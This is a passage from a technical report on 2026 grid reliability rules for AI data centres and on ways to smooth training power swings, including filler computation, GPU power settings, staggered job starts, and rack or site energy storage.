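**March 2026.** The working group's next white paper, NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026), covers gaps in the rules on ride-through, electrical distortion and operators' tools, among other topics. The group ranked the risks by likelihood and impact to decide which needed standards, alerts or voluntary guidelines.

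**May 2026.** On 4 May NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives the reason: loads were disconnecting and oscillating within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to react. The alert itself, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), contains seven "Essential Actions" for grid companies:

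1. Collect data for modelling each computing load, including its fastest expected ramp and what the site will be used for.
2. Study how much more load each area can take, and which faults could make many data centres disconnect together.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
4. Test new sites at full load, at no load and, if possible, with the voltage 10% above and below normal.
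5. Make sure that ordinary faults do not cut off computing loads, and work with customers to help their sites stay connected.
6. Install recorders that run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with the sites' operators, and give them instructions when needed to prevent emergencies.

Despite the name, grid companies do not have to take any of these actions, and NERC cannot fine them for declining. They only had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. The report required answers to 33 questions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

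NERC suggests that planners ask operators what share of a site will be used for training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing. The answers are relevant to identifying workloads from outside. They are self-reported, but planners could compare them with data from the new recorders.

NERC's guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads*, came out in the same month and is also voluntary. It recommends that grid companies limit the size and frequency of load oscillations, and that AI training sites meet the limits with smoothing software, chip settings or energy storage. When a grid mode is poorly damped, operators could ask a site to postpone work that makes its load oscillate. The guideline also recommends that operators hold reserves for the largest credible loss of load, much as they do for the loss of a large generator.

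On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose approval makes NERC's standards binding in the United States, ordered NERC to file standards for computing loads by 31 December (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). PJM quotes FERC as wanting "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". On 22 July, PJM had the largest load loss in its history.

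The standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In May NERC was considering a threshold of 20 MW at 60 kV, so the final version leaves out many smaller sites. Their exclusion matters for disconnections because individual losses in July 2024 were as small as 2 MW.

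PJM's August summary of the draft standards describes a limited first phase. Transmission owners would have to set connection requirements for computing sites, and planners would have to specify the data needed to model them, including when the sites disconnect and how they recover. This phase would not set a minimum voltage dip that a data centre must ride through.

**November 2026 to now.** Patel (2026) reported on 2 December, in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, that NERC and PJM had sent FERC separate proposals in November. In one filing that month, PJM said it wants to study connection requests from large loads and new generators together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. The proposals need FERC's approval to take effect, so NERC's standards for computing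 loads are not yet in force in early December 2026.

Ride-through rules will take longer. On 30 July NERC's working group published a draft white paper with a minimum standard for staying connected during voltage dips and restoring load afterwards. PJM expects it to become part of a mandatory standard in 2027. *Large Load Risk*, from Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, says the working group recommends building on measures ERCOT recently adopted. ERCOT's ride-through rule was still a proposal in February 2026.

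### Which limits have numbers

| Subject | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a site's load | Less than 25 MW in any five seconds, unless a study justifies more (ATC, Midwest) | In force since 2025 |
| Highest grid frequency after a load loss | 60.4 Hz (Texas) | ERCOT's official limit for brief peaks |
| Voltage ride-through | Texas has a rule; NERC has a draft minimum | Texas rule adopted; NERC standard expected in 2027 |
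| Ramp rate | None in NERC's guideline | Left to each transmission owner |
| Size of oscillation at each frequency | None in NERC's guideline | Proposals by several grid operators |

Chatterjee and colleagues named four organizations that were proposing oscillation limits in April 2026: ATC, ERCOT, the grid operator in Alberta, and the utility that runs Long Island's grid. Some of the limits cap the peak-to-peak swing within a frequency band, and others keep a load's oscillations away from poorly damped grid modes and the natural frequencies of nearby generator shafts. California's grid operator, CAISO, followed in June with its *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), a draft based partly on simulations of AI-training data centres.

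Texas has the most at stake because its grid is smaller than the Eastern one and large loads are connecting fast. In February 2026, ERCOT had 5,728 MW of large loads operating and another 17,181 MW with at least their planning studies approved. In January, it was still developing a method for judging how much a load's power may vary. This is difficult partly because nobody knows how much variation a generator can safely take. Electranix asked the industry whether some level, such as 2% or 10% of a generator's rating, would be acceptable at any frequency, and how much repeated twisting a shaft can stand over many years.

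NERC's guideline suggests setting ramp limits in megawatts per minute, the usual unit for power stations. The 100,000-chip site in the earlier example ramps at 300 MW per second, or 18,000 MW per minute, but its average load barely changes from one minute to the next. A limit in megawatts per minute would therefore either rule out the swing or fail to detect it, depending on the meter's averaging interval. Existing standards for balancing supply and demand have a similar gap, because most measure performance over 30 minutes or longer.

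Enforcing an oscillation limit also requires instruments that can measure the oscillations accurately. The international standard for phasor measurement units guarantees accuracy only up to 2 Hz or 5 Hz, depending on the class of device. That range covers the oscillations from most training steps, but not the 14.7 Hz or 23 Hz oscillation. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that these devices can understate fast swings, so a site that breaks its limit may appear to comply. NERC's guideline says that accurate measurements above 5 Hz may need waveform recorders, but it leaves the sampling rate to the grid companies.

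### Outside North America

Ireland's grid operators have gone furthest on ride-through among the cases outside North America described here. *Large Demand Facility Fault Ride Through Issue and Proposed Solutions* (2025), from EirGrid in the Republic and SONI in Northern Ireland, proposes changing the grid code for large users of electricity. Ireland's largest recorded loss, 321 MW, is small compared with Virginia's, but a small island grid has far less generation to absorb it.

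ESIG cites NERC and Finland's grid operator, Fingrid, as the sources for its list of recommended requirements, which includes ramp rates and both slow and fast cycling of the load.

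## Smoothing the load with software and chip settings

If a training site's power swings exceed the utility's limit, its operators can raise the lowest draw, reduce the highest draw or change the timing of the work, all with the chips they already have. Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have each raised the lowest draw by running useless arithmetic on chips while they wait for one another.

This filler computation uses extra electricity, and larger swings take more of it to remove. At the 100,000-chip site, filling the dips completely would raise the average draw from 91 to 100 MW, which is 10% more energy. If the chips fell almost to idle in the dips, filling them would raise the average from 73 to 100 MW, which is 37% more.

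Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate the yearly cost at gigawatt scale in the tens of millions of dollars. Scaling the example up ten times gives a similar figure. Filling the 30% dips would then take an extra 90 MW on average, which would cost about $39 million a year at $50 per megawatt-hour.

### The PyTorch setting and Meta's filler

The best-known story about filler concerns PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training models. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* that Meta accidentally released a PyTorch setting that makes GPUs "compute fake numbers" during exchanges. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, including Patel, call the setting "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup=1". Both accounts therefore have the same source, and neither shows the code or names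 the engineer who wrote it.

Ardestani and colleagues, engineers at Meta, describe a different design for the company's GB200 cluster. They considered starting the filler only when power was about to drop, but this would have required substantial changes to PyTorch. They could not start it from power readings because the cluster's meters were too slow. Instead, they chose a filler that runs all the time once an environment variable, a value that a program reads when it starts, switches it on. They do not name the variable. Patel may be describing an earlier system, or the same one inaccurately.

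Meta's filler runs on the GPU's matrix-arithmetic units, called Tensor Cores, to keep them busy. It uses only numbers held in registers, the small stores beside those units, so it takes no space in the chip's cache or main memory. It also times its own instructions. If they take longer than a set threshold, training probably needs the same part of the chip, so the filler stops using that part.

The filler can draw nearly 800 W per GPU, or about 66 MW across the 83,000 GPUs. It slows training by less than 3%, which is equivalent to losing the work of at most about 2,500 GPUs. The paper gives no figure for the extra energy.

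The cluster trace mentioned earlier, in which filler removes the training pulses, may come from the site's ordinary monitoring system. If so, it is good evidence that filler removes slow pulses, but weak evidence that it smooths a one-second cycle. The filler also responds to competition for the chip, not to measured power, so it cannot guarantee any particular level in megawatts.

### Microsoft's Firefly

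Firefly, which Choukse and colleagues built at Microsoft, starts the filler when it detects that a GPU has run out of work. Starting it whenever the software begins an exchange might be simpler but could mistime it, because power drops when the last computing finishes, and an exchange may begin before or after that.

GPU power readings are also too slow for this job. Reliable readings arrive about every 100 milliseconds, but the fastest swing in the utility specification described earlier, at 20 Hz, repeats every 50 milliseconds. Firefly instead checks activity counters every millisecond to see how much of the GPU is busy. When activity falls below a preset level, Firefly runs matrix multiplications sized to the power needed, which can raise a GPU's power draw to 100% of its TDP. Software of this kind can also make power change more gradually during start-up or shutdown by adjusting the filler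 work in steps or staggering it across GPUs.

Stopping the filler is harder than starting it, because the counters show a GPU running filler as busy whether or not training has resumed. Firefly therefore has to pause the filler periodically to check. This slows training, though the engineers kept the total slowdown below 5%. Reading the counters every millisecond also uses a considerable number of CPU cores and some of the bandwidth between the CPUs and GPUs.

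Firefly's main weakness is reliability. It uses NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets two programs share a GPU, and a fault in one can crash the other. A bug in the filler could therefore stop a training job on thousands of chips. Power draw would then fall to idle, with no filler running to soften the drop.

Cloud customers usually control their rented GPUs directly, so a provider can't install Firefly without their cooperation. Firefly may also need retuning when the job changes. The engineers considered using a low-priority job as filler so that the electricity would do some useful work, but saving and restoring that job's state would delay both the smoothing and the training.

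### Oracle's heartbeat

*A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, from Oracle's cloud division, describes another way to detect when training resumes. Software repeatedly sends the GPU a probe that does almost nothing, so the time it takes to finish depends mostly on how long it waits behind other work. Oracle calls the average of these times the Average Elapsed Time (AET).

The controller compares the AET with two thresholds. If the AET is below the lower threshold, the GPU is idle and the controller starts the filler. If it is between the two, the controller changes nothing. If it is above the upper threshold, the filler is competing with training, so the controller stops the filler at once. Unlike Firefly, the controller does not have to pause the filler to detect this competition.

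In Oracle's example, each measurement combines 100 probes, and the software waits at most 25 microseconds for each probe, so a measurement takes at most 2.5 milliseconds. The controller reacts after about two measurements, or 5 milliseconds.

That is fast enough for an ordinary training step. If power at the 100,000-chip site dropped for 5 milliseconds before the filler fully restored it, the amplitude of the 1 Hz wave would shrink from 15.5 MW to about 0.3 MW. Even if the filler blocked all training for 5 milliseconds at the end of every dip, it would lengthen a one-second step by only 0.5%. A 20 Hz ripple is harder to fill because, if each dip lasts 25 milliseconds, a fifth of it has passed before the filler starts.

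Oracle shows the method holding power fairly steady, but on a synthetic workload rather than a real training job. It reports "minimal performance degradation" without giving a number. The company considers even a 5% slowdown too much for a run lasting hundreds of days, since it would add about ten days to a 200-day run.

The method adds little load to the GPU but needs a dedicated high-priority CPU thread for each GPU. Engineers have to set the thresholds separately for each type of machine, because the probe's timing varies with the GPU, its driver and its clock speed. The AET also measures waiting rather than power, and two equally busy GPUs can draw quite different amounts of power. Oracle checks the result against slower power readings. Since Oracle's filler shares the GPU through MPS, it presumably carries the same risk of shared crashes as Firefly.

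### The GB200's built-in controls

NVIDIA's GB200 has power-smoothing controls built into the chip. Choukse and colleagues describe four settings, which a customer can change from inside the rented machine. The cloud provider can also change them from outside the machine, without access to the customer's software.

The ramp-up rate limits how fast a GPU's power may rise, in watts per second. Suppose a utility allows the 100,000-chip site to increase its power by 1 MW per second. Each chip's power may then rise by 10 W per second, and the site takes 90 seconds to go from 10 to 100 MW. Training is slower during the ramp because the chips can't use their full power.

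The ramp-down rate limits the fall in the same way. A chip with no work left has to burn electricity to come down slowly.

The minimum power floor is the least a GPU may draw while a job is running. Between the floor and the ceiling, the ramp limits don't apply, so power can change as fast as the work requires. A high floor wastes energy but avoids slowing training. If a chip fell to 100 W in every pause and could then increase its draw by only 10 W per second, it would need a minute and a half to return to full power.

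The stop delay is how long the GPU stays at the floor with no work before it begins to ramp down. A delay of ten seconds would cover the 8.9-second checkpoint mentioned earlier, so the load would not ramp down and up again. A shorter delay saves energy.

Of these, the floor usually uses the most extra energy, because it applies in every training step. With a floor of 90 MW, the example site draws an extra 6 MW on average to fill its dips. After a crash, a controlled descent from 90 to 10 MW at 1 MW per second uses about 0.9 MWh more than an instant drop, the same extra energy that the floor uses in nine minutes of training.

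The paper tests the controls in two ways. In the first, real GB200s ran an artificial load that alternated between high and low power, with the floor set at 65% of TDP. The load repeated the same pattern throughout the main part of the test, then stopped. The recorded power rose gradually, alternated above the floor, stayed at the floor for the stop delay and then fell slowly. This is good evidence that the settings work as designed, but an artificial load can't show their drawbacks for a training job.

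The second test used Microsoft's power simulator to apply a 90% floor to the H100 training trace described earlier. The floor raised the job's energy use by 10.5%. If the GPUs alternated between full TDP and a tenth of it, this increase implies that they spent about 12% of the time waiting. The increase would be larger for a job with longer pauses.

The effect of either floor depends on how far power would fall without it. The table shows both floors applied to the 100,000-chip site, excluding brief overshoots above TDP.

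| Floor | Job that dips to 70 MW | Job that dips to 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 MW swing | 90 MW swing |
| 65% of TDP | 30 MW swing, no extra energy | 35 MW swing, 23% more energy |
| 90% of TDP | 10 MW swing, 7% more energy | 10 MW swing, 33% more energy |

It is unclear how long the hardware can sustain this smoothing. The feature has a limited life that depends on how often it runs and how much extra energy it uses, and GB200s contain a counter that tracks how much remains. Choukse and colleagues call the expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but Oracle says that built-in smoothing on some newer NVIDIA racks lasts only one to two years. Neither gives test data. NVIDIA engineers helped write the first account, and Oracle was presenting an alternative, so an operator would want to check the counters on its own machines before relying on either claim.

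### A limit the chip settings cannot meet

Suppose a job draws 100 MW and the utility allows rapid swings of no more than 10 MW. On the GB200, operators can set the power floor no higher than 90% of TDP and the limit on short peaks no lower than 110%. The load can therefore swing between 90 and 110 MW, a range of 20 MW, which exceeds the utility's limit.

This example from Choukse and colleagues assumes that GPUs use all 100 MW. If GPUs used only 70 MW and the rest of the load stayed constant, the range would be 14 MW, which is still too much.

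The result also depends on where the utility measures power. A rack's power supplies normally absorb the brief peaks above TDP. If none reached the meter, the load would range from 90 to 100 MW, which just meets the limit but leaves no margin. With the peaks included, only a job drawing 50 MW or less would meet the limit.

The engineers suggest adding filler like Firefly's where the hardware floor is too low. Filler can raise the lowest draw to 100% of TDP, but if the peaks still reach 110%, the draw still varies by exactly 10 MW. Filler also brings back the software's reliability problems. For most sites, they prefer to combine the chip controls with energy storage in the racks.

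NVIDIA's later GB300 racks use such a combination. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, capacitors in the power supplies handle the quick swings during training, while the chip controls handle its start and end. The chips therefore no longer have to burn power in every step. A power cap rises gradually at the start. When a GPU's average power falls to idle level, a "power burner" keeps the draw up in case work resumes, then tapers it off. Operators can adjust the settings with NVIDIA's management tool or through Redfish, a standard protocol for managing servers.

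### Lowering the peaks

An operator can also shrink the swing by capping each GPU's power, which saves energy instead of wasting it as filler does. In projections by Ardestani and colleagues, lowering the GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W reduced its performance by only 5%. If the chip falls to 120 W between bursts of work, its swing shrinks from 1,080 to 880 W, or about 19%.

Meta lowered its power limit for another reason, to fit more GPUs into the same power supply. That raised the cluster's projected output by 9%, but the added GPUs largely restore the site's total power swing. A lower limit helps the grid only if the operator leaves some of the freed capacity unused. Oracle says operators often cap GPUs cautiously at first, until they know that a job's power draw won't cause problems.

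### Google's compiler

Google trains many of its models on its own chips, called TPUs. Its smoothing method works in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. The compiler processes the whole program before it runs, so it can plan for pauses that Firefly and Oracle's controller have to detect as they happen.

In a test by Google Cloud, the method cut the size of the power fluctuations by nearly half. The chips' temperature swings also halved, from about 20°C to 10°C. With careful tuning, performance fell by less than 1% and average power rose slightly.

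The slowdown is smaller than Meta's or Microsoft's, but so is the reduction in the swing. Halving a 30 MW swing leaves 15 MW, which would still exceed a 10 MW limit. The method also requires control of the compiler. Google designs both the compiler and the chip, but a cloud provider that rents out NVIDIA GPUs often doesn't control the customer's program or how it is compiled.

### Changing when and how the chips train

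When several independent jobs share a site, their dips in power need not coincide. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (Zhu, Tian and Xu, 2026) simulates a data centre with an average load of about 15 MW, where each new job is delayed by up to four seconds.

For two jobs with equal waves of amplitude A and frequency f, starting the second d seconds later gives a combined amplitude of

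2A × |cos(πfd)|

if the waves would otherwise coincide. The half-second delay that cancels two 1 Hz waves leaves 0.91A at 0.7 Hz, so the best delay depends on the job.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing the start time. Mean-square fluctuation is the average of the squared deviations from the mean, so halving every deviation cuts it by 75%.

| Start time | Mean-square fluctuation, 0.2–2 Hz | Full range of power | Average wait |
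|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible | 0.79 MW² | 4.7 MW | 0.5 s |
| Random | 0.26 MW² | 3.5 MW | 2.5 s |
| Coordinated | 0.20 MW² | 3.2 MW | 2.2 s |

Randomly delaying the jobs' start times cut the mean-square fluctuation in power by 67%, and coordinated delays cut it by 74%. Random delays therefore provide most of the benefit without a forecast of the jobs' power draw.

The simulated jobs stayed in step unusually well. When they started as early as possible, their 1 Hz cycles were still closely aligned several minutes later. Real jobs with slightly different step frequencies drift in and out of alignment regardless of when they start. Coordinating their start times would then bring little lasting benefit, although their power swings would already cancel part of the time without it. Zhu and colleagues leave the effect of forecast errors to future work.

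Staggering is no help to a site that runs one large job, because its chips have to stay in step.

A single job can reduce its power swing by doing more of its communication while it computes. Suppose better overlap at the 100,000-chip site shortens the wait from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds, while computing still takes 0.7 seconds. Each step then takes 0.8 seconds instead of one, so training runs 25% faster. The main wave moves from 1 to 1.25 Hz, and its amplitude falls from 15.5 to 7.3 MW.

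Overlap is the most attractive remedy, within its limits, because developers already want this speed-up. It shortens the 30 MW drop in power but doesn't reduce its size, and the new frequency could be closer to a grid mode. Meta designed its GB200 cluster for software that overlaps the two kinds of work effectively, but it still needed filler for the remaining waits.

Less synchronous training would remove the cause of the swing. In asynchronous training, a chip applies its update without waiting for every other chip, so the chips' dips in power come at different times and partly cancel out.

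This approach can impair what the model learns, because a chip may contribute a correction to an outdated version of the model. Choukse and colleagues cite earlier research that found trade-offs in accuracy and in convergence, meaning how reliably training settles on a good result. A less accurate model might need more training, though more training may not close the gap. If a job needed 10% more steps, it would use roughly as much extra energy as the simulated 90% floor, and it would also take longer.

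The engineers still urge developers to explore such methods, provided convergence does not suffer. They report no power measurements from a large asynchronous job, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

An inference scheduler can smooth power draw by splitting the prefill of a long prompt into chunks instead of running it as one heavy burst. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) found that chunking reduced the average power ramp by 7% to 35%, with the largest effect on the busiest servers. Chunking did not reduce peak power, and it can't smooth a change that affects all the servers at once.

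### What operators use in 2026

Published accounts give a better picture of what exists than of how often operators switch it on.

| Measure | Hardware | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on filler | NVIDIA GB200 | Meta has run it on a region-scale training cluster |
| Firefly | NVIDIA GPUs | Microsoft built and tested it; its paper does not describe routine use |
| Heartbeat-controlled filler | NVIDIA GPUs | Oracle says it has adopted it, alongside other methods |
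| Power floor and ramp limits | NVIDIA GB200 | Built into the chip; operators choose whether to use them |
| Start-up cap and power burner | NVIDIA GB300 | Offered with the racks |
| Compiler-based smoothing | Google TPUs | Google has published a test |
| Staggered starts | None | Simulation only |

The strongest evidence that smoothing is used at scale comes from Meta. Nobody seems to have published what share of GB200 or GB300 jobs run with the built-in controls on, or which settings they use. An analyst can't tell from the hardware alone whether a load curve is smoothed, and filler work can hide the training rhythm.

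Smoothing has not solved the problem everywhere. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (August 2026) reported that training still puts particular strain on sites' power supplies. Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive, told Fortune that a 1 GW facility may draw 1.5 GW for a split second. His figure is better read as a warning about extreme cases than as a typical value, because he runs a company that is developing equipment to manage such fluctuations, and a 50% overshoot is far above the 10% to which operators can limit a GB200.

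Filler, chip settings and storage can all fail, so Choukse and colleagues recommend an independent backstop that continuously monitors the site's power spectrum and slows the chips if power swings at a dangerous frequency start to grow. If that did not work, the backstop would cut power to some circuits, in coordination with the site's other controls. Cutting power would remove load suddenly, so operators would have to keep each cut small enough for the grid to absorb.

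## Smoothing the load with batteries and capacitors

Filler work keeps a site's power draw steady by using electricity during every pause. Batteries and capacitors instead charge while the chips draw little power and discharge while the chips draw a lot. The grid then supplies only the average, and the chips still get full power when they need it.

The load of the 100,000-chip site alternates between 100 and 70 MW and averages 91 MW. If the grid supplies a constant 91 MW, storage charges at 21 MW during each dip and discharges at 9 MW for the rest of the step. Storage wastes little energy, though Choukse and colleagues say it wastes none. If a tenth of the energy passing through it turned to heat, the loss would average about 0.6 MW, compared with the 9 MW that filler adds.

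### How much storage a site needs

Let S be the size of the swing, r the share of each step at high power and T the length of the step. The average is r × S above the low level, so storage charges at that rate during the dip, which lasts (1 − r) × T. It therefore has to hold

E = S × r × (1 − r) × T

If power swings by 30 MW and is high for 70% of a one-second step, this gives 30 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 = 6.3 megajoules (MJ), or 1.75 kWh, about what a small electric heater uses in an hour.

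A crash requires far more storage. Suppose a 100 MW job stops at once, but the utility wants the site's draw to fall evenly to zero over five minutes. The grid delivers an average of 50 MW during that time and the chips use none of it, so storage has to absorb 50 MW × 300 s = 15,000 MJ, or about 4.2 MWh. That is almost 2,400 times the energy storage needed to smooth the training step.

| Event at the 100,000-chip site | Storage needed | Per chip |
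|---|---|---|
| One-second step, 30% drop | 6.3 MJ | 63 J |
| One-second step, fall almost to idle | 18.9 MJ | 189 J |
| Ten-second step, 30% drop | 63 MJ | 630 J |
| Checkpoint of 8.9 seconds at 18 MW, with grid draw held at 91 MW | 650 MJ | 6,500 J |
| Crash, with grid draw falling over five minutes | 15,000 MJ | 150,000 J |

Capacitors suit short power swings. Unlike batteries, they store energy in an electric field rather than through chemical reactions, so they can charge and discharge within milliseconds and survive huge numbers of cycles. But they store little energy for their size, and a rack has no room for the thousands of times more capacitors that longer swings would require.

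Batteries store more energy, but they can only accept it at a limited rate. A 4.2 MWh battery taking in 100 MW would fill in two and a half minutes, but site batteries commonly run for two or four hours at full power. A two-hour battery that can accept 100 MW holds 200 MWh, nearly 50 times what the crash requires. The battery also has to stay partly charged, so that it has room to absorb a crash and enough energy to supply a sudden start.

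Chip controls are often cheaper for these rare events. Burning 4.2 MWh after a crash costs about $210 at $50 per megawatt-hour.

### Where to put it

The power swing passes through all the equipment between the chips and the storage, so the location of the storage determines what it protects.

| Location | What gets a steady load | What still carries the swing |
|---|---|---|
| Rack power supply, or a battery in the rack | Everything from the rack's input to the grid | Chips, voltage regulators and wiring inside the rack |
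| Row of racks | Equipment between the row and the grid | Rack power supplies and the row's cables |
| Site | The grid connection, and generators on the grid side of the battery | UPS, distribution equipment and racks |

Choukse and colleagues prefer to put storage in the rack. In a large training job, the servers' power draw rises and falls together, so storage higher in the power system loses its usual benefit of averaging across many servers. Racks already convert the supply to direct current, which batteries and capacitors use. Failures also matter less when storage is spread out. If 1% of the example site's racks lost their storage, a 0.3 MW swing would return, whereas the failure of a single site battery would bring back all 30 MW.

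A rack battery can buffer longer power swings than capacitors. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) describes a power supply with three parts: a filter that removes fast ripple, a converter that keeps the rack at 400 volts, and a battery that charges or discharges through a two-way converter. The filter alone would have to store an unreasonable amount of energy to buffer swings lasting several seconds.

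Mughees and colleagues point out that storage adds parts that can fail inside the rack. It also raises the cost of every rack, while much of the benefit goes to the grid, so it is hard to decide who should pay.

### NVIDIA's racks

The power supplies in NVIDIA's GB300 racks contain electrolytic capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU and take up about half of each unit's volume. That is just above the 63 joules in the example, which assumes a chip that draws 1 kW and a supply that can use all the stored energy. More powerful chips, deeper drops and longer steps require more storage. Storage too small to remove the whole swing still removes part of it. With ten-second steps and the same 30% drop, 65 joules would remove about a tenth of the swing.

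NVIDIA tested the design by measuring a power shelf in a GB200 rack with the old and new supplies. The new supplies cut peak draw from the grid by 30% and removed most of the rapid variation while the rack trained a Megatron language model.

A 30% cut in peak power suggests that the test job had deep or long dips, or brief peaks well above its average. Perfect smoothing of the 100,000-chip site would lower its peak by only 9% with the 30% drop, and by 27% if the chips fell almost to idle. The test is good evidence that the capacitors work on a real training job, but weaker evidence that a site would meet a utility's limit, because NVIDIA reports the lower peak but not the remaining swing at each frequency.

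The newer Vera Rubin racks store 400 joules per GPU in capacitors, and the GPUs continuously monitor the capacitors' charge. NVIDIA says this cuts peak current by up to a quarter and that sites no longer need huge batteries to absorb large power swings. That may be true for ordinary training steps. But the capacitors for all 72 GPUs hold 28.8 kilojoules, enough to run a rack drawing 190 to 230 kW for about 0.13 to 0.15 seconds, so after a crash the chips would still have to burn power to bring the load down slowly.

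Battery makers still expect to sell batteries to sites with these racks. Fluence's *Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory Reference Design*, a sales leaflet, advertises site batteries for smoothing AI loads and keeping the site connected to the grid during voltage dips.

### Reacting in time and staying charged

Storage that reacts late can make a swing worse. If its output lags the load by d seconds, a wave of amplitude A and frequency f shrinks or grows to

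2A × |sin(πfd)|

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the response time of lithium-ion storage at about 100 milliseconds. If the storage lagged the load by that much, 62% of a 1 Hz oscillation in power draw would remain. Above about 1.7 Hz, the remaining oscillation would be larger than the original. With a lag of 10 milliseconds, only 6% of the 1 Hz oscillation would remain.

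Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report Tesla's position that site batteries can follow changes in load over milliseconds, seconds and minutes, while capacitor banks cannot smooth swings that last seconds. The battery's inverter may well be that fast, but the delay also includes the time to measure the load and calculate a response. In Tom's Hardware's *Tesla targets AI data centers with massive Megapack batteries*, Tesla says training loads can swing by 90% at up to 30 Hz. One cycle at 30 Hz lasts 33 milliseconds, so even a short delay matters.

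One solution, described in *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026), is to place a battery and supercapacitors at the site's boundary. The battery handles slow changes in power draw, and fast changes are handled by the supercapacitors, which store more energy than ordinary capacitors but much less than batteries.

Another approach is to anticipate the next swing. Ko, Zhu and Shim (2025), in *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor*, combine the same two devices with repetitive control, which uses errors from earlier cycles to correct the next one. This reduced both ramps and step swings in their simulations, but the correction would be less accurate if real steps varied in length. Mughees and colleagues cite simulations in which forecasts one second ahead let storage prepare for abrupt changes. In those simulations,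 the grid's frequency varied much less than with storage that only reacted.

*Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) describes a controller that works without forecasts and concentrates on power swings near the grid's natural frequencies. A search procedure chooses the controller's settings by testing them on many simulated workloads. This approach makes sense when storage is limited, because removing a swing near a poorly damped natural frequency helps the grid more than removing an equal swing at another frequency. The settings would need updating if the grid's natural frequencies changed.

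The controller also has to keep the storage from filling up or running out. Suppose the example site has 40 MJ of storage and its controller holds the grid draw at 91 MW. If the job's average draw then falls to 90 MW, the storage gains 1 MJ every second and fills in well under a minute. The controller therefore has to let the grid draw follow the job's average. If the grid draw follows slowly, the storage may fill up, but if it follows quickly, slow swings reach the grid, including some at the frequencies of inter-area modes.

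### The combined design and its backstop

Choukse and colleagues, engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, simulated storage using their H100 training trace. They rated rack storage better than filler or chip controls on energy use and training performance, but also rated it the most expensive of the three. They propose combining rack storage with controls on the chips.

When a job starts, the GPUs limit how fast their power draw rises. During training, rack storage absorbs the power swings of each training step. If a long pause fills the storage, the GPUs hold their draw at a floor until there is room again. When the job ends or crashes, they burn extra power so that their draw tapers off gradually. The racks have to send the storage's charge level to the GPUs. Otherwise the GPUs might waste power while the storage still had room, or let their draw fall when it was full.

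This combination can meet the 10 MW limit that the GB200's settings alone could not. Cutting a 30 MW swing to 10 MW at the example site takes 4.2 MJ of storage, or 42 joules per chip. For larger sites, the engineers suggest adding site batteries to cover longer changes.

If the rest of the design fails, the independent backstop described earlier slows chips and then disconnects circuits. It has to act quickly, because at 5% damping a 2 Hz oscillation approaches its full size in about five seconds. With five seconds of readings, it can distinguish frequencies about 0.2 Hz apart, enough to find a strong swing near 2 Hz but not to measure its frequency precisely. The engineers do not report a test of the backstop, so its speed and false-alarm rate at a working site are unknown.

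### Wear and cost

A one-second training step puts storage through 86,400 cycles a day. In the example, each cycle moves 1.75 kWh in and out, or about 151 MWh a day. For a 4.2 MWh battery, that is equivalent to 36 full charges a day. If the battery could handle 5,000 full charges, it would reach that limit in about four and a half months. For a 200 MWh battery, the same load is less than one full charge a day. These figures probably overstate the wear, because shallow cycles usually wear a battery less than deep cycles moving the same energy, but they show why a small battery is a poor choice for smoothing this load.

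Fortune, citing the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres on reliability, and others who work with operators, reports that some smoothing batteries needed replacing within months or even weeks. Choukse and colleagues, by contrast, rated the lifetime of rack storage as high. A difference between batteries and capacitors may explain the disagreement, but neither source gives measurements that would settle it.

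Choosing a battery chemistry involves a similar compromise. According to Mughees and colleagues, lithium iron phosphate dominates new installations because it is safe and lasts for many cycles. Lithium titanate also has a long cycle life but costs too much per kilowatt-hour. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of storage methods, finds that engineers still lack good models of battery wear under AI loads and good methods for sizing several layers of storage together.

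Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues quote prices of $38–80 million for a 100 MW battery that lasts two hours and $76–157 million for one that lasts four. They estimate that a battery suitable for a gigawatt site would cost nearly $1 billion, without replacing the site's UPS or diesel generators.

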